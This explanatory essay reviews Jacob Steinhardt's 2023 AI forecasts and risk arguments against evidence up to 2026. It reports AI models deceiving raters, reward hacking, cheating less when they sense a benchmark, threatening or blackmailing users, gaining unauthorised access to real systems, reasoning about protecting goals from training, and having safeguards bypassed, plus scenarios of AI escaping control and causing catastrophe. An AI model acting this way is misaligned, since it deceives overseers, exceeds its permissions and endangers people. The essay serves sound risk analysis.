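In June 2023, Steinhardt applied these lessons to a longer period in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He thought AI often surprised people because they imagined the best current system with whatever improvements felt reasonable. He recommended extending the past rate of progress, then adjusting for anything likely to speed it up or slow it down. Eighteen months earlier, he had warned that extending trends is unreliable on its own. Here he gave wide ranges, each covering the middle half of his probability distribution,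 and said that even these were probably too narrow.

GPT2030 is his name for a hypothetical language model with the abilities, speed and computing resources he projected for 2030. He predicted five properties:

1. It would be superhuman at some tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly protein engineering.
2. It would process words about 5 times as fast as a person thinks, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times.
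3. Its developer could run many copies at once, with enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. The range was 0.4 million to 10 million.
4. The copies could pool what they learned, because they would be identical. A million copies learning for a day would gain about 2,500 years of experience.
5. It would learn from unfamiliar kinds of data, such as molecular structures and network traffic, and might form concepts that people do not have.

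Steinhardt's forecast for model speed was fairly modest. He put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, and measured GPT-4 at 493 tokens a minute in April 2023. He saw commercial pressure for faster models, but larger models are slower to run. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very uncertain which effect would be larger.

Steinhardt expected the main limit on GPT2030 to be autonomy. Models in 2023 could produce only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before getting stuck. His "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At five times human speed, it would need attention every several hours. It would therefore have the most effect on tasks that suit its skills, need no slow or costly physical experiments, and either can be split into small steps it performs reliably or can be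 checked automatically.

Mathematics meets all three conditions, and Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to outcompete most professional mathematicians. He gave even odds that it would prove more of five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and prove them faster. In machine learning, he expected models to run experiments and write up the results while graduate students and scientists chose the direction and judged the findings. He was less confident that models could do physical work, giving a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself.

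The essay covers faster research and misuse, but not misalignment. The first commenter called this omission conspicuous and argued that GPT2030 would understand its own situation and pursue goals, so Steinhardt should explain why it would not be a powerful adversary. The commenter also raised two objections to the forecast. First, if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a 2027 model would speed it up substantially, and the abilities forecast for 2030 would arrive sooner. Second, a model able to work reliably for a day on many different tasks would quickly learn to work for weeks, months or years.

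### 1.8 million years of work

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer with enough machines to train GPT2030 could use them afterwards to run many copies. Steinhardt bases the largest number in the essay on this difference. He begins with GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ to produce one token. The computation used for training could therefore produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need roughly 3,400 years to match that.

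He then scales the figure up to 2030:

- He expects a training run in 2030 to use about 10²⁸ operations, or 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. This is the geometric mean of a projection from past trends and an estimate from Metaculus.
- According to the Chinchilla scaling law, the best size for a model grows with the square root of the computation used to train it. The cost of running the model grows with its size, so the ratio of training cost to running cost also grows with the square root. The square root of 33,000 is about 180.
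- GPT-3 was four times larger than the ideal for its training budget. A model of the right size would have been four times cheaper to run, which adds a factor of 4.

Multiplying 3,400 by 180 and 4 gives about 2.5 million years. Steinhardt then lowers the 180 because developers may run short of text. The ratio would grow only 8-fold if high-quality text were a hard limit, but it might grow 300-fold if models generated their own training data. He settles on 100 and reports 1.8 million years.

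Steinhardt's stated steps give 1.36 million (3,400 × 4 × 100) rather than 1.8 million. The larger number is almost exactly 4/3 of the smaller, the ratio he uses to convert words into tokens. Without that conversion, at 380 tokens a minute, the GPT-3 figure is about 4,500 years, and 4,500 × 400 is 1.8 million. He may have carried over an earlier estimate that left the conversion out. The difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 million to 10 million.

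His claims about how quickly the copies could finish this work are less well supported. He writes that because each copy runs at five times human speed, they could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. He adds that the copies could run at 125 times human speed if their total output fell to a fifth, and do 360,000 years of work in three days. But both amounts of work require as much computation as training the model did, so on the same machines they would take about as long as the training run, however fast each copy ran. Elsewhere in the essay he allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years. After a run that long, finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many machines, and finishing in three days would take about 150 times as many. Steinhardt thought a developer might manage a tenfold increase if it had strong reasons.

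### The record by the end of 2026

The forecast for mathematics has come true more than three years early. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided much of the approach, but Steinhardt's test required only proofs of ordinary journal theorems that were already stated and ready to prove, and the Riemann hypothesis is a far harder problem of the same kind.

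Autonomy has also improved faster than he expected. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the figure would pass 100 hours by the middle of 2027. These results are only loosely comparable to his forecast, because a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures, and METR's longest tasks have answers that can be checked. Even so, his forecast of "several human-equivalent days" for 2030 now looks too low.

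Forecasters with much newer data have made the same mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's predictions from mid-January. By early March, the prediction for the length of software tasks AI could complete was clearly too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The author later thought this had been proven wrong, but on review found the case more ambiguous.

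Steinhardt expected models to become superhuman at finding and exploiting software flaws, partly because a model can keep searching large amounts of code for longer than a person would. That forecast is at least on course. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

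AI research looks much as Steinhardt described it, with models running experiments and people judging them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This division of work may not last until 2030. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

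It is too early to judge the other predictions. Checking the forecast of 1.8 million years would require knowing how much compute a leading model from 2030 takes to train and run, and developers may not publish this. Steinhardt had a similar difficulty with GPT-4 in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, because OpenAI had released too little about its training for him to be sure what had improved its scores. The forecast of 2,500 years of learning a day also depends on whether developers let millions of copies learn from their users and pool what they learn.

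## How does the 2023 essay argue that AI could cause a catastrophe?

The GPT2030 essay forecast what a model might be able to do, but not why it might act against its developers' wishes. Steinhardt took up that question in *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*, published on 31 October 2023. Most of the essay is about misalignment, which he thought people found less intuitive than misuse. He compares the danger to that of pathogens. AI systems adapt to their training data much as organisms adapt to their environment, so they may acquire traits nobody designed. A system that escaped control could also copy itself, as a virus does.

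The argument has five steps:

1. Developers do not build most of a model's abilities piece by piece. The model acquires them from data, and new ones can appear unexpectedly as models grow.
2. New abilities can lead to unwanted drives.
3. Training will limit most of these drives, but probably not all of them.
4. A drive without limits pushes a system to acquire power and resources, because these help with almost any aim.
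5. A system that seeks power and is also very good at hacking and persuasion could do grave harm. Steinhardt considered such a system plausible by 2030.

### How models acquire unwanted drives

A drive, which Steinhardt had mentioned in 2022, is a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its surroundings towards some outcome. It is unwanted if nobody built it in and it has undesired consequences. A chatbot that makes up a fact shows unwanted behaviour, and it has an unwanted drive if it then keeps trying to convince a user who doubts the fact. Steinhardt avoids the word "goal" because a system can do a lot of damage without having one.

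Reward hacking is one source of unwanted drives. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) trained a network to optimise the speed of traffic on a highway. It blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but made traffic worse overall. This depended on the network's ability to block ramps, and Steinhardt argues that each new ability may open up a way to score well that the designers did not foresee. When people provide the score, the ability to fool them is one example.

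He had described how this might happen in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (February 2023). The essay gives two rules for predicting new abilities: an ability is likely to emerge if it would help a model do better in training, and complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models and datasets grow. Under both rules, deception becomes more likely. Steinhardt defines deception as misleading a supervisor because this earns at least as much reward as doing the task, which doesn't require intent. He thought mild forms already existed, such as ChatGPT falsely claiming not to know an answer.

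Suppose human raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, and a deceptive one gets 6.5 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does. If p is the chance of going unnoticed, deception earns 6.5p + (1 − p) on average, which is more than 6 only when p is above about 91%. A model whose chance of going unnoticed rose from 90% to 92% would therefore switch from never deceiving to always deceiving. Steinhardt expects a smoother change in practice because the chance varies between questions, but deception could still rise quickly in models that are already good at it. If raters gave detected deception −20 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 98%, so deception would start later, but raters would then catch very little of it.

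The calculation assumes that training finds the highest-scoring strategy, but it often doesn't. Some recent evidence suggests that models behave better when detection seems likely. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. This was a quick test in a single environment, and Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on the wider benchmark. But a developer who saw only the 7% figure would underestimate how often the model cheats.

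The February essay also covers optimisation, which Steinhardt defines as the ability to choose from a wide range of actions based on their long-term consequences. For example, a digital assistant responsible for someone's success and well-being might gradually persuade them to lower their standards. A model trained only to predict text could still learn to optimise, because people write with plans in mind and often write about people with plans. Steinhardt gave a probability of more than 50% that emergent deception and emergent optimisation would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

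Drives can also come from a skill that generalises badly. Cats evolved to hunt because it helped them survive, but well-fed cats still hunt birds and mice. Steinhardt's main AI example is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney insisted to one user that the year was 2022 and accused them of being unreasonable. It threatened users who might reveal its rules, and told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Steinhardt suggests that a useful drive against misinformation may have combined with examples of manipulation in the training data. He also suggests that an instruction to keep the rules secret may have become a drive to stop anyone from revealing them.

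These explanations are guesses, but Anthropic later gave a similar one for its own models. It attributed Claude's blackmail threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic also said it had removed the behaviour from newer models, so developers may be able to correct a drive once they notice it.

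A model that learns to reward hack can also start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. This is better evidence for Steinhardt's second step than Sydney is, because researchers could trace the wider misbehaviour to reward hacking in training.

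### Tendencies that grow with size

Drives show up mainly in long conversations, which are hard to study systematically. Steinhardt therefore also uses evidence from single answers, and calls these patterns tendencies instead of drives. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models of different sizes trained to be helpful and harmless. The models tended to agree with whatever views a user seemed to hold, and they gave less accurate answers to users who claimed to have little education. Both tendencies appeared at about 10 billion parameters and increased with size. The models also stated a desire to persuade and cooperate with other agents to achieve their goals, though this is weak evidence of what they would do. These statements began at about 6 billion parameters in the language model and 1.5 billion in the reward model.

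In February, Steinhardt had written that models trained only to predict text also agree with users, which would mean that ordinary text encourages this tendency. An October footnote corrects this claim. Those models had probably received further training, and the blogger nostalgebraist had found no such tendency in OpenAI's base models, which are trained only to predict text. The correction makes developers' later training a more likely cause, and that training is easier for them to change than the text on the internet.

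Steinhardt also cites Pan's study and one by Leo Gao and colleagues (2022) as evidence that reward hacking gets worse with scale and sometimes emerges suddenly. In his own February summary of Gao's results, he makes the narrower claim that overfitting to a reward model increases smoothly as developers optimise harder against it.

### From drives to power

Most human drives, such as thirst, stop once they are satisfied, though ambition may never stop. Steinhardt expects training on varied tasks to give models similar limits, because a drive that dominated a model's behaviour would make it do badly at everything else. This is the strongest objection to his argument, but he gives three exceptions. Some drives, such as convincing others that the system is useful, may help so consistently that training never limits them. Later training on a narrower set of tasks may remove a limit that the model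 had learned. And a drive that is rarely active may go uncorrected if it always helps when it is active in training. For example, a drive to stop harmful information from spreading could help a model refuse bad requests in training, then lead it to threaten users after release.

Steinhardt expects that, without countermeasures, models will have at least some drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A sufficiently capable model told to maximise a company's profit might sabotage competitors or lobby for favourable laws, and if its developers told it to obey the law, it would keep looking for ways around it. Even a model with a drive to discover facts about physics would benefit from more equipment and computing power. The researcher Steve Omohundro described such drives in 2008, and they are now known as convergent instrumental subgoals.

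The argument is weakest where it moves from having a drive to seeking power. The three exceptions show how training might fail to limit a drive, but a drive can lack limits and still be narrow. For example, a chatbot can threaten users to keep its rules secret without needing a data centre. To seek power, it would also have to make long-term plans and carry them out better than the people trying to stop it.

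Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman dispute that last condition in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022). They argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much with long-term strategy, and that people can use AI systems with short-term goals to compete with any that have long-term ones. Steinhardt's point about text and plans shows that models will learn to plan, but not that they will out-plan people who have their own AI tools. The length of the tasks models can complete has grown quickly since 2022, which weakens Barak and Edelman's case, but these tasks still take days, not years. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a more recent post on Barak's blog, does not rule out a takeover by a chain of increasingly capable systems, but describes it as less likely than before and predicts warning signs.

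Some 2026 incidents could count as warning signs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

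Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases. In four hacking tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. This could excuse the behaviour, but Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the targets were real. However, Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercise and never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents, and that some tried to stop. A search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe. The incidents support Steinhardt's claim that models overpursue the goals they are given, but they do not show models seeking power.

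*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) offers evidence on the claim that training will limit drives. Højmark and Newman, researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, occasionally reasons, without being prompted, about how its actions might affect its later training. It seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers' own, which is reassuring about those goals. But a model with a bad drive could use the same reasoning for deceptive alignment, the strategy Steinhardt described in 2022. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training, which would connect it to the first of Steinhardt's two sources.

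### Why misuse makes misalignment worse

Steinhardt's discussion of misuse is shorter because it was not his area of expertise. He adds mass surveillance, propaganda and engineered viruses to the cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons he listed in 2015. He also gives a new reason to worry about autonomous weapons. Generals and soldiers may refuse the most unlawful orders, and drones would remove that check. Restricting AI to a few actors would not solve the problem, since they could use it for surveillance or war, but making it widely available would spread dangerous technology.

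His more original claim is that misuse increases misalignment. People who train a model for an attack reward more aggressive behaviour than people who train a helpful chatbot. Steinhardt's example is North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. An AI system built for such an attack might develop drives to infect new targets and copy itself, and so do damage far beyond Sony. People who misuse AI are also likely to take fewer precautions. Steinhardt thought developers could probably solve misalignment if they worked hard at it, so he expected much of the remaining risk to come from those who did not make that effort.

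He supports this by noting that Sydney behaved much worse than GPT-4. But Microsoft, which made Sydney, was not trying to misuse it. The comparison shows that careless development makes models behave worse, even when the developer isn't malicious.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to Steinhardt's Sony example, because an attack on a defined target spilled over to others. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic considered the behaviour in its own four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyber-attack. This fits Steinhardt's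 claim that misuse brings out worse behaviour. None of these incidents shows that a model would develop a lasting drive to copy itself.

Incautious release is also no longer hypothetical. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the basic problem does not depend on their exact figures. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber-attacks by itself, and Højmark and Newman found the same model reasoning about its own training.

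Criminals already use AI for hacking. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They did not exploit new kinds of weakness, their tools were easy to detect, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. This is evidence of misuse, not of misaligned drives, and it partly supports *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model, such as better computer security.

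That defence may get harder. A week later, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is relevant to the last step of Steinhardt's argument, and makes his forecast of strong hacking abilities by 2030 seem likely to come true.

### Four scenarios

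On 10 November 2023, Steinhardt followed the essay with *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, which describes four ways that AI could cause human extinction, permanently disempower humanity or permanently destroy key infrastructure. The scenarios involve "GPT2030++", which has the abilities of GPT2030 and also plans, makes decisions and understands the world at least as well as a person. His median date for such a system was 2035.

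1. **Information.** A user gets a model to collect physics facts in a loop for weeks. Its drive to acquire information overrides its safety training, and it hacks into data centres to run more copies of itself. When it works out that people will try to shut it down, it attacks power grids and communications.
2. **Competition.** Companies hand business decisions to AI systems and make them as ruthless as regulators will tolerate. One system develops cheap household robots with a hidden means of producing poison, waits until people have bought hundreds of millions, and uses them to eliminate its competitors and anyone who resists.
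3. **A cyber-attack that spreads.** A government trains a model to attack one target by copying itself between computers. Some of the smaller copies lose the restriction to that target, outcompete the rest and permanently lock people out of their digital devices.
4. **A virus.** Terrorists steal a model that understands biology, recruit a few biologists and spend two years making a virus deadlier and more infectious than natural ones.

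Steinhardt gives each scenario a probability of between 3% and 20% that "something like it" is possible. For the scenario to happen, a system would also have to attempt it and succeed, so the figures cannot be added up to give a probability of catastrophe. He considers the competition and cyber-attack scenarios the most plausible, followed by the information scenario and then the virus.

Working out the details made Steinhardt somewhat less worried. Two biologists thought the virus scenario was probably infeasible as written, partly because the terrorists could not test versions of the virus on people. But the biologists thought other routes might lead to a virus that killed 1% to 10% of the world's population. Computer engineers told him running a large model across hijacked home computers would be about 1,000 times less efficient than running it on specialised chips.

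That loss matters to the information scenario. Steinhardt assumes that GPT2030++ needs 10¹⁴ operations per token and that a person thinks at about 4 tokens a second. Running 2,500 copies at human speed would take 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 30% of the capacity of the 3,500 advanced chips that one smaller data-centre company already had. In a week, that many copies could do nearly 50 years of work. On home computers they would need 10²¹ operations a second, more than ten times his highest estimate for a hijacked network, so he finds the data-centre route more plausible. In the GPT2030 essay he had assumed that people think about twice as fast, which would halve the number of copies that the same computing power could run at human speed.

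Commenters raised more basic objections to the information scenario. One pointed out that if a single user could cause this, a system with a hundred million users would produce thousands of similar cases at once, and developers would probably learn of the danger from early, clumsy attempts. Another noticed that the scenario requires the model to follow a habit and be inventive at the same time. A model that continues the pattern of its earlier outputs should keep looking up physics facts, whereas breaking into data centres to do it faster is a new plan.

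The competition scenario avoids this problem, because companies themselves train the systems to be ruthless and inventive. One commenter also thought people were more likely to give AI economic power gradually than to lose it to a single rogue agent. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that companies will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. But a system could pass that test by being reliably profitable while doing harm that its owners do not notice or do not mind. Competition would then reward the owners for trusting it further.

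### Research and regulation

Steinhardt concludes that researchers and regulators should tackle misalignment and misuse together, since some of the scenarios would still be possible if only one were solved. He does not say what the regulations should be. He had been more specific about research in February, when he recommended looking for deception and planning in existing models, making models honest even where people cannot check their answers, and studying how models learn to optimise.

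In 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann to build open tools for understanding AI systems. One of them, Docent, helps people search and summarise long records of what AI agents have done. This addresses a difficulty he had raised in the October essay, that drives are hard to study because they appear only over long interactions.
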